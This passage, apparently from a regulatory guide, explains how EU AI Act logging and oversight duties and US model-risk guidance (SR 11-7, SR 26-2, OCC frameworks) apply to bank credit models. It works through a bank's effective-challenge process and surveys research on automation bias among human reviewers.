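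Suppose a stadium lawfully uses face recognition to find banned supporters, and the system matches a man at the gate. The stewards may not turn him away because of the match until two people have each compared the images. The Act does not make clear whether the second check is separate if the second person can already see that the first has pressed "confirm". A draft European standard on human oversight, listed by the German standards institute DIN as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on mechanisms to keep such reviewers independent and another on technical means of preventing the use of identifications that nobody has reviewed.

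Article 12(3) requires the log of such a system to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The stadium could therefore prove who confirmed the match, but the log would not have to show how long they looked at the images or why they agreed.

### What the log of a credit model records

Credit-scoring systems fall under the general logging duty in Article 12(1) and (2), which does not require the log to identify a reviewer. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

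CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard on logging, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, which is very different from recording human judgement. An authority or provider should be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The events it describes include changes in input data, accuracy, data quality and security status. An event can also be an expected change that fails to occur, so a log could show that the bank's income data had not been refreshed for a month.

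A log that meets Article 12 might show that version 4.2 of the model scored an application at 10:42 and recommended refusal. It does not have to show whether a reviewer opened the payslip or suspected that the model had missed a bonus. Providers may choose to log overrides, which would help the bank monitor the model, but Article 12 does not require logs to include the reviewer's reasons. In the draft standard, the clause on people involved in a review appears only under remote biometric identification. These logs would therefore be weak evidence of meaningful human involvement under the GDPR, because they mostly record what the software did.

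### The bank's duties as deployer

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank might satisfy the weakened literacy rule in Article 4 by offering a course, but still breach Article 26(2) by assigning oversight to someone who understood none of the course.

The Act does not define "support", but it should at least include enough working time, access to the documents, and someone who can answer questions about the model. If reviewers reported that nine minutes was too little for self-employed applicants and the bank ignored them, the bank would struggle to show that it had supported its reviewers. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so the bank does not need a particular team size or job title.

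Deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the bank has reason to think that using the model as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use and inform the provider and the authority without undue delay. Reviewers therefore need a way to report what they notice to someone with the power to suspend the model. One strange score for a part-time worker may mean nothing, but that person should be told if all five reviewers see such scores every week.

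The Act deems a financial institution to have met the monitoring duty if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. This exception does not cover Article 26(2), so a bank that follows those rules still needs overseers who are competent and have authority.

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation they hold under financial services law. The Act does not specify whether the six-month minimum also applies to them, so the bank would be safest to keep its logs for at least that long. If a vendor hosts the model and controls the logs, the bank should secure access to them by contract.

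Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to cover a dispute over a loan. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the CEN draft would require logs to be kept longer, until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. Neither period applies to the bank's own review records, which the system may not generate.

### Two documents that describe the oversight

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe the oversight measures, including any technical features that help deployers interpret the output. The instructions must also cover the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. Where appropriate, the provider must report how the system performs for particular groups of people. The model's error rate for applicants with short employment histories, for example,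 would help a reviewer decide which files need more time in a way that a bare instruction to "exercise professional judgement" would not.

The second document is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires certain deployers to complete before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. It therefore applies to the bank but not to an ordinary private employer using recruitment software. The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the instructions, and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise.

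The bank must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the assessment's results. The authority will then have the bank's written description of its oversight. If the bank states in the assessment that trained officers read every file, and its records later show that they did not open most of them, the assessment will be evidence against the bank.

The 2026 amendments allow deployers to refer to their data protection impact assessment, or include parts of it, where it already meets an Article 27 duty. This saves work, but the bank should check what it reuses, because a data protection assessment may describe in detail how reviewers handle refusals without stating who can stop the model.

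### Standards and guidelines still in preparation

If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that its system complies with the requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The standards on logging, transparency and human oversight were still in development.

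Older guidance can be confusing because it refers to a single draft standard, prEN 18229-1, for logging, transparency and human oversight. The Spanish AI supervisor's guideline on human oversight (AESIA, 2025) did this in December 2025. The standard now has three parts, and prEN 18229-1 covers only logging. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, submitted that part for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. Part 1 refers to an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which was also unfinished in June, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). Part 2 covers transparency, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Part 3, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight, and DIN ran a public enquiry on it in Germany from 7 August to 7 October 2026.

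The draft of Part 3 divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of these headings implies that a person must approve every output in advance, which is consistent with the wording of Article 14. The draft also covers how quickly overseers must react, overload, and testing for automation bias. Testing for this bias would go further than the Act, which refers only to awareness of it. DIN says the standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it is unlikely to settle whether a bank has chosen the right overseers or given them enough time.

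The Commission also has to issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments extended this task to Article 26, so the guidelines should eventually explain deployers' duties as well. In its May draft on classification, the Commission said they were still to come. Until they are published, AESIA's guideline is a practical substitute, but it does not bind authorities elsewhere.

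The amending regulation left the text of Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 unchanged, but it created a way to limit some of these duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act does, and Article 14 is among the provisions it may limit. This option does not cover credit scoring.

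### What the provider and the bank must be able to produce

If the hypothetical bank developed its lending model itself, it is both provider and deployer and needs both sets of evidence below. A bank that buys a model can also become its provider. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, this happens if the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. For example, a bank that started using a marketing model to refuse loans would have given the model a new purpose of this kind. Under the amended Article 25, the vendor would have to tell the bank about the model's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that the model must not be turned into a high-risk system.

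The Act explicitly requires some of the items in the table, such as the instructions, the logs and the impact assessment. It does not mention others, such as a list of who can stop the model, but the bank would find it hard to prove compliance without them.

| Subject | Provider | Bank as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Design of oversight | Technical documentation that assesses which oversight measures the system needs | Procedures that put the deployer's measures into practice |
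| Instructions | Instructions for use, with oversight measures, accuracy and known limitations | Evidence that staff follow the instructions |
| Overseers | Interface and explanations that give overseers the five abilities | Names of overseers, with proof of their competence, training, authority and support |
| Override and stop functions | Test results showing that both functions work | A list of who can use each function, including substitutes |
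| Logs | A working logging function and any logs the provider controls | Logs under the bank's control, kept with its financial services documentation |
| Monitoring | A plan for monitoring the system after sale | Governance records, and any reports to the provider or authority |
| Fundamental rights | Information on risks that the bank needs for its assessment | The impact assessment and proof of notification |

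### Fines

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act as first adopted, sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that breach their duties, including the duty to build a system that meets Article 14. The same maximum applies to deployers that breach Article 26. A banking group with a turnover of €4 billion could therefore be fined up to €120 million for assigning oversight to people without the necessary authority. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps.

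Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A bank that overstated how thorough its reviews were could fall under this provision. The €15 million maximum does not cover Article 27 duties, so the penalty for skipping the impact assessment depends on national law. The national financial supervisor, which already inspects the bank's lending, normally enforces the Act for a bank's credit model.

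## Carrying out and documenting effective challenge under US bank guidance

The AI Act requires people to oversee a lending model during its use, while the US guidance on model risk is about experts who examine how the model works and get its faults corrected. In SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, the Federal Reserve called this work "effective challenge" and defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed parties who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depended on a combination of incentives, competence and influence.

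Under SR 11-7, people had stronger incentives to challenge a model if they were separate from its developers and if the bank's pay and culture supported them. To be competent, they needed technical knowledge and modelling skill. They also needed influence, because a correct criticism might otherwise change nothing. That influence came from explicit authority, stature in the organisation and the backing of senior management.

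Under SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 in 2026, the Federal Reserve expects the people who challenge a model to have appropriate expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to effect any change. Expertise and standing are much the same as SR 11-7's competence and influence. The main difference is that independence has replaced incentives. Suppose a bank's validator, the person who tests its models, reports to the risk department but earns a bonus for every model that launches on time. She is independent of the developers on the organisation chart, but she has a reason to go easy on them. SR 11-7 covered this problem directly, whereas SR 26-2 mentions misaligned incentives only as an example of a conflict of interest between reporting lines, so a bank could more easily overlook her bonus.

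SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of model risk. SR 11-7 defined it as the potential for adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, but SR 26-2 counts only financial consequences. If a model wrongly refuses a creditworthy applicant, the error therefore matters under SR 26-2 mainly as lost business for the bank, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR is concerned with the harm to the applicant.

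### Validation and documentation in the two texts

Validation means testing whether a model performs as expected. Both texts divide it into an assessment of the model's design, a comparison of its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring while the bank uses the model. They differ in how firmly they prescribe when a bank should validate a model and who should do it.

SR 11-7 told banks to review each model at least once a year. It also said that validators should generally have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. SR 26-2 sets no interval. The Federal Reserve says timing depends on factors such as the model's purpose, how often it changes and what data are available. It also says the quality of a validation depends more on its rigour than on the bank's organisational structure. Validation should normally come before first use. If an urgent business need makes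 that impossible, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. For models a bank considers immaterial, it may only need to list them and monitor whether they become more important.

These changes should make little difference to a model that recommends 1,000 refusals a week, because the 2026 text still calls for comprehensive and rigorous oversight of models that matter to the business. A bank that bought such a model from a vendor would still need to validate it, even if the vendor withheld the code. The bank could compare the model's scores with what borrowers later repaid.

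SR 11-7 called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it worked, its limitations and its key assumptions. SR 26-2 has only two sentences on documentation and does not include this test. It does mention that documentation can support the tracking of recommendations, responses and exceptions, which are the main parts of a record of effective challenge. SR 11-7 also called for banks to keep an inventory of all their models, while SR 26-2 describes an inventory as common industry practice.

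### Overrides, from 1997 to 2026

US supervisors paid attention to overrides of credit scores long before 2011. In Bulletin 1997-24, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told management to review tracking reports on its scoring models, including how overrides performed. The OCC (1997) also listed excessive overrides among the problems its examiners had seen. A person quoted in American Banker's *OCC Bulletin Cautions Bankers About Applying Credit Scoring Models* warned that a bank that overrides too often may not apply the same lending criteria to everyone.

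The concern in 1997 was therefore too many overrides, while a European court looking for token review would be concerned about too few. Both concerns can be justified. A branch manager who approves low-scoring applicants he knows socially is exercising human judgement, but he is also treating other applicants unfairly.

*Model Management Best Practices*, by the scoring company FICO, distinguishes two kinds of override. A lender makes a high-side override when it declines an applicant who scored above the cut-off, and a low-side override when it approves one who scored below it. Reviewers at the hypothetical bank see only recommended refusals, so all their overrides are low-side. FICO advises lenders to give every override a reason code and to avoid vague codes such as "miscellaneous".

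SR 11-7 treated overrides as evidence about the model. It told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and to track and analyse how they performed. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, was often a sign that the model needed revision or redevelopment.

SR 26-2 does not mention overrides. Its closest passages cover user feedback and overlays, which are adjustments a bank makes to a model's output from outside the model. The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on the day the new guidance came out (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, Bulletin 2026-13, 2026). As a result, neither of the two documents that told national banks to track how overrides performed is still in force. The agencies may not have meant to discourage this tracking, since the 2026 text is much shorter than its predecessor and drops many other details.

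Other supervisors still have explicit rules on overrides. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires developers and validators to analyse the reasons for overrides and assess whether weaknesses in the model caused them. Banks must limit how often and how far staff override a model, and must recalibrate or replace any model that they override frequently and materially.

An EU lender should be careful about copying the limits. If the hypothetical bank told its reviewers to override no more than 2% of refusals, an applicant's lawyer could argue that the reviewers lacked the authority Article 22 requires. It would be safer to let a high override rate trigger an investigation of the model and leave the reviewers' decisions in place.

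### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose the bank's credit model scores part-time workers too low. It recommends refusing anyone who scores below 422. A validator who neither built the model nor uses it looks at borrowers whom the bank approved with scores from 422 to 433. Within a year, 6% of the full-time workers (480 of 8,000) and 4% of the part-time workers (80 of 2,000) defaulted. The default rate among full-time workers did not fall to 4% until scores of 434 to 445. She concludes that the model marks part-time workers down by about 12 points.

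A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but her figures cover only people who got loans. She checks the override records for evidence about refused applicants. Over two years, reviewers approved 300 part-time applicants who had scored between 410 and 421, and 12 of them defaulted, again 4%. This supports her conclusion, but the reviewers presumably picked the strongest files, so the other applicants in that range might have done worse.

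On 1 March she records a finding with the calculation and her estimate that the fault affects 60 refusals a week. She recommends that the developer correct the model by 30 June and that the bank reopen the past year's refusals of part-time applicants in the affected range.

The developer replies in writing on 15 March. He accepts the figures but disputes their interpretation. He points out that all the loans date from years when jobs were plentiful, and argues that employers may cut part-timers' hours first in a downturn. He proposes to monitor the gap for another year. This is a serious objection, so the validator repeats her test on loans the bank made shortly before the 2020 recession. The gap shrinks but is still nine points.

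They still disagree, so under the bank's policy the dispute goes to a committee chaired by the chief risk officer. The head of lending supports the developer because a new version of the model would delay a product launch. On 5 April the committee orders the correction anyway. Until it is ready, an overlay will add nine points to part-time applicants' scores. The committee refuses to reopen the old cases, as the validator wanted, because it expects the cost to outweigh the new business. The minutes record that reason and name the executive who accepted the remaining risk. Effective challenge does not require the committee to agree with the validator on every point.

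The developer then finds the cause, which is that the model counts short hours twice, once through lower income and again through a separate variable for contracted hours. He removes that variable in version 4.3, and the validator repeats her test and finds a gap of one point. The bank releases version 4.3 and switches off the overlay on 14 June. The validator checks a week of live scores and closes the finding on 21 June. In her closing record, she cites the original finding, the retest and the release log, lists the one-point gap as a known limitation, and sets a date for the next check.

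### Documents that prove influence

This challenge leaves a lot of paper behind, and some of it is nearly worthless as evidence.

| Document | What it can prove |
|---|---|
| Calendar entry and attendance list | People met |
| Minutes stating that the committee "noted" the validation report | The report was on the agenda |
| Validation report with its data and code | Someone competent examined the model, if another expert can reproduce the results |
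| Developer's written reply | The finding reached the developer, who responded to its substance |
| Decision ordering the change over the head of lending's objection | The validator had backing against a business interest |
| Change record and release log for version 4.3 | The bank changed the model |
| Validator's retest and closing record | The change fixed the fault, and someone other than the developer checked it |

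No single document in the table proves that the validator had influence. The release log shows that the model changed, but the developer might have planned that change before the validator wrote anything. An outsider would need to see that the finding came before the change and that the developer's earlier plans did not include removing the variable. The committee's decision is valuable because it records a disagreement. If the minutes had recorded only that "a constructive discussion took place", nobody could tell whether the validator had changed anyone's mind.

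The bank can also show its validators' influence through the record of all their findings. If they raised 40 findings in a year and 25 led to changes, they evidently have some influence. The evidence is weaker if every finding about a profitable model ended with an executive accepting the risk. A good model may give validators nothing to correct, so the best evidence may come from their other work, such as a model they kept out of use.

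Besides influence, effective challenge requires independence and good incentives. To prove these, the bank would need to produce records of the validator's reporting line and her bonus terms. Internal auditors may later test whether the whole process ran as described over a period, but only if the bank has kept these records.

### Why approving a loan file is not effective challenge

A loan officer's review of a single refusal does not meet the conditions for effective challenge, though it may be careful and valuable work. The officer may be an expert on payslips and household budgets but know little about statistics. She also uses the model every day, so she is poorly placed to judge it independently.

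The biggest obstacle is that she can decide only the application in front of her and can't change the model. If she approves a part-time applicant whom the model scored at 415, the next applicant with the same details will also score 415. Even if the bank's reviewers overrode all 60 mistaken refusals each week, the model would keep producing 60 a week.

Reviewers' overrides become useful to a challenge when somebody analyses them together. In the example, the overrides supplied the only repayment results for loans scored below the cut-off. This analysis requires each record to include the score, the model version and a specific reason for the override, and the bank must be able to link the record to the resulting loan account. If reviewers had given "other" as the reason for all 300 approvals, the validator could still have calculated the default rate, but she would not have known why they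 disagreed with the model.

The validator also needs to know how many refusals the reviewers confirmed. At 60 a week, they would have seen about 6,000 part-time applicants in that range over the two years, so 300 overrides would be one in 20. If they had seen only 400, the same 300 overrides would suggest that they had already noticed the fault and were routinely correcting it by hand. In that case, she should have heard about it from them long before she ran her test.

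The validator should also share information with the reviewers. The Federal Reserve notes that people who use a model's output benefit from understanding the model's limitations and from supplementing the output with other analysis. Once the validator had recorded her finding in March, the bank could have told its reviewers to look more closely at part-time applicants' files. A dated message telling them this would have improved the reviews with almost no effort and provided further evidence that the bank had acted on the finding.

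### The legal weight of SR 26-2

The promise that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with SR 26-2 changes less than it may seem to. Under rules on the role of supervisory guidance that the agencies adopted in 2021, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, including SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve refers to those rules in the footnote that preserves supervisors' power to act on violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices.

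Because of this distinction, an examiner cannot object that a bank skipped a step recommended in SR 26-2. She could object that the bank lent heavily based on an untested model, suffered large losses and could not explain them, if this amounted to an unsafe or unsound practice. A serious case could end in a formal order or a fine. A good record of effective challenge would help the bank defend itself, even though no rule requires one.

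Other laws may also require some of the same work. In US lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination regardless of the model-risk guidance. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender that uses an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a scoring system to meet certain conditions, including periodically revalidating the system.

Bulletin 2026-13 states that the guidance applies to all community banks, subject to its own limits, so the $30 billion threshold is not a strict cut-off.

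SR 26-2's definition of a model also excludes some decision tools. It covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic or fixed rules with no such theory behind them. If the hypothetical bank replaced its model with the rule "refuse anyone who has missed two payments", the guidance would probably not cover the rule, though applying it automatically could still breach Article 22. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, however much a bank relies on them.

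### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

If the OCC supervised the bank and the bank switched to a language model that read applications and drafted refusals, OCC examiners would now have a separate document to consult. On 4 November 2026 the agency issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order of September 2026. It uses the term for the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential, rather than for a machine that surpasses human beings.

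The framework covers credit decisions among other uses. It has 16 components in six groups, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since SR 26-2 already deals with other models. Its central idea is that controls could tighten as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

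Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the framework's definitions of two forms of human oversight. A human in the loop generally reviews and approves an output or action before the bank uses it or carries it out. A human on the loop actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. Including practical ability is useful because a supervisor with authority may still be unable to intervene in time. For example, an agent might approve 500 loans while she looks for someone who can switch it off. The choice between the two forms may depend on the consequences of an error, how easily the bank can reverse it, how autonomous the system is and how many cases it handles.

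The component closest to SR 26-2 is "Model Risk Management Extensions". Two others, "Documentation & Auditability" and "Internal Audit & Independent Challenge", are the most relevant to proving that a challenge took place. The OCC places these two in a group called Assurance, together with testing and vendor risk. That group is meant to provide evidence that controls keep working effectively, so a policy written at launch would not be enough. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must review or suspend it. Such a document would give an independent challenger something to test. If it required a person to review every refusal of a self-employed applicant, the challenger could look for refusals sent without a review.

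Independent challenge is harder to organise for language models than for statistical scorecards. A validator can rerun the same version of a scorecard and get the same score each time, but a language model may give different answers to the same application, and its vendor may update it without the bank's involvement. The framework lets the scope, frequency and independence of model-risk work vary with such features, and it suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation.

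The framework binds banks even less than SR 26-2 does, since the OCC wrote it for its own examiners. It creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A bank would still be sensible to read it before an examination, as it shows what examiners may ask about.

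The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote does not identify the reviewer or describe any resulting changes. An examiner would have good reason to ask for more detail if a bank made the same statement about its loan refusals.

### State examiners and the promised request for information

In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for state regulators, also published an AI playbook with the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). Most of these banks have far less than $30 billion in assets, so the playbook reaches many banks for which SR 26-2 was not mainly intended. It also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators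 Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

*State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November, states were making AI oversight part of routine supervision and setting expectations for banks about documenting their use of AI. Examiners may start by asking where the bank uses AI. A bank without an up-to-date inventory could fail to answer, because a business unit may have bought a tool that the risk department doesn't know about and therefore can't challenge.

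The federal agencies have not yet decided what should apply to the systems they excluded. In April the OCC said the promised request for information would come "in the near future", but the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. A request for information only invites comments, so even a prompt one would not have produced new guidance by now. State attorneys general have urged Congress to bring agentic AI under closer control (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

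### Relief from box-ticking, or the loss of a standard

The agencies present the 2026 guidance as an improvement. The Federal Reserve cites fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and emphasises that practices should suit each bank's own risks. There is some evidence that the old guidance had come to be used as a checklist. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its model-risk guidance did not require them to validate models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had been treating annual validation as mandatory. A team that spends most of its time on annual reports about minor models has less time to find out why the lending model underrates part-time workers.

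The opposing argument is that a common standard protects people who challenge models. Under SR 11-7, a validator under pressure from an impatient head of lending could point to a text that supervisors had used for years. Smaller banks looked to it as well. The introduction to ProSight Financial Association's *Model Risk Framework for Medium-Sized and Small Banks* (2025), for example, starts from the 2011 guidance. A validator can still cite SR 26-2, but the head of lending can reply that no examiner will criticise the bank for ignoring it.

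In March 2026, before the new guidance appeared, *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* (Xiao, 2026) reported that some risk managers were warning that the United States was substituting auditors for supervisors, which could compromise independence. Internal auditors work for the bank they audit, so they cannot fully replace an outside examiner.

Opinions also differ on whether excluding newer AI from the guidance leaves a serious gap. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, argues that every existing governance function, from procurement to internal audit, will have to update its assumptions for machines that act without being asked. It challenges banks to name the individual accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template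 for regulating AI*, is more optimistic, arguing that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

The case for relief seems strongest for minor models, on which annual validation probably achieved little. It is much weaker for analysing overrides of a model that affects thousands of applicants. A banking group that dropped this analysis because SR 26-2 no longer mentions it would save little money, since reviewers have already assessed the cases and disagreed with the model. Its EU lender would also lose some of its best evidence that reviewers can change a decision.

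## Designing a review that can change the outcome

Overrides are good evidence that reviewers have influence, but they help applicants only if reviewers disagree with the model when it is wrong. In experiments, people often accept bad recommendations from an AI and reject good ones. How often this happens depends partly on choices the bank makes before a reviewer opens any file: which cases to send her, when to reveal the model's recommendation, what else to show her, whether to require permission for an override, and how many cases to assign her.

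### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni et al., 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier solved sums against the clock and decided how much of a small loan to repay, so the researchers knew who would have been the better choice. Some professionals decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

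The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, but participants followed the fair one no more often than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly above chance. Yet the generic AI shifted their choices against Italians. The person deciding is unlikely to notice if a recommendation sways one decision in twenty, but over thousands of decisions that influence changes who gets a loan.

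The results on gender are less clear. Without AI, participants somewhat favoured women. According to the report's summary, the generic AI turned this into a bias against women, but the detailed results show only a smaller bias against men.

Participants also chose poorly, although their pay depended on the applicants they picked. Bankers with the generic AI chose applicants who repaid about 110 points on a loan of 100, when following the AI would have brought them 120. The AI's advantage may be overstated, since the researchers did not evaluate it on separate data. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Some overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant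 they preferred, a problem that a bank guarding only against rubber-stamping would miss.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Other experiments have found far more deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with AI recommendations, some of which the researchers had made racially biased. Participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With a severely biased AI, they chose its preferred candidates roughly 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The applicants were equally qualified, so participants had little basis in the files for rejecting the recommendation.

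Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI advice. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the advice was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

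*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. Automation bias occurred in 3.9% of the cadet sample and 9.0% of the public sample, but the cadets' training did not seem to make them correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected the experts' decisions.

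The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. A bank therefore can't assume that a rate of automation bias measured in radiology applies to its loan reviews, but it can change the interface and what it holds reviewers accountable for.

### Which cases to review

A bank can send reviewers every refusal, a selection based on risk, or a random sample. Article 22 of the GDPR generally requires the hypothetical bank to have every refusal reviewed unless an exception applies. If one does, the bank can choose among the three.

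Suppose 50 of the week's 1,000 refusals are unsound, and the five reviewers have 9,000 minutes in total. If they read only the 200 riskiest files, they can spend 45 minutes on each. Those files might contain 30 of the 50 errors, but nobody would look for the other 20. A random sample of 100 files would contain about five errors, so reviewing it would help few applicants. But it would give the bank a rough estimate of the model's error rate. Five errors in 100 files are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

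The argument for selecting files by risk is that human judgement matters more in some than in others. The research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable particularly in ambiguous cases. Reviewers may also stop paying attention if the model is nearly always right. In Dell'Acqua's 2022 study *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 résumés with AI of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately.

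Signals from outside the score, such as a payslip that contradicts the application form, are a better way to choose files for review than closeness to the cut-off score. Some of the worst errors produce scores far from the cut-off. For example, a salary with a missing zero produces a score so low that the refusal looks safe.

The bank can also review every refusal but vary the depth. If reviewers spend 25 minutes on each of 200 files and five minutes on each of the other 800, they still use 9,000 minutes. The bank could choose 150 of the 200 by risk and 50 at random from the rest. The random files would show whether there are errors in cases its risk signals did not flag. Five minutes must still be enough to consider all the relevant data, so the short reviews would suit only simple files.

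### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own decision before the software shows the model's. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this "pre-commitment", partly because it leaves a trail for later analysis.

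Reviewers who make their own judgement first can still be misled by an AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. The rate of automation bias, 38 in 560 or about 7%, would be higher if it excluded assessments in which the AI agreed with the expert and so could not mislead them.

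Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's seems to give reviewers less protection against deferring to the AI when they are unsure of their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 trials in which people solving visual puzzles gave an answer and then learned that the AI's was different. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident in their own, and 35.9% when they had been most confident. The study had only 27 participants, so the exact figures are unreliable.

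Neither experiment tested showing the AI's answer at the start. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) did, with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether its advice was right or wrong. Committing to an answer first may therefore make reviewers more stubborn as well as more independent.

Hiding the score from reviewers at the hypothetical bank would achieve nothing, because they see only cases the model recommended refusing. The bank could instead create a separate blind queue of 100 recommended refusals and 100 recommended approvals a week, so that reviewers could not tell which recommendation a case had received. Adding the 100 approvals would cut the average time per case from nine minutes to just over eight. But the bank would learn how often reviewers reach the model's recommendation without seeing it, and it would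 catch some mistaken approvals.

### Showing more than the model's own account

A reviewer who has only the information given to the model has little to add. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had the same few facts about each applicant as the generic AI, and they did no better than random selection.

Loan officers at a Chinese lender had more information to work with. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. An AI first recommended approval or refusal, along with an amount and an interest rate. An officer then talked to the applicant online for about half an hour and made the final decision. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans in the sample.

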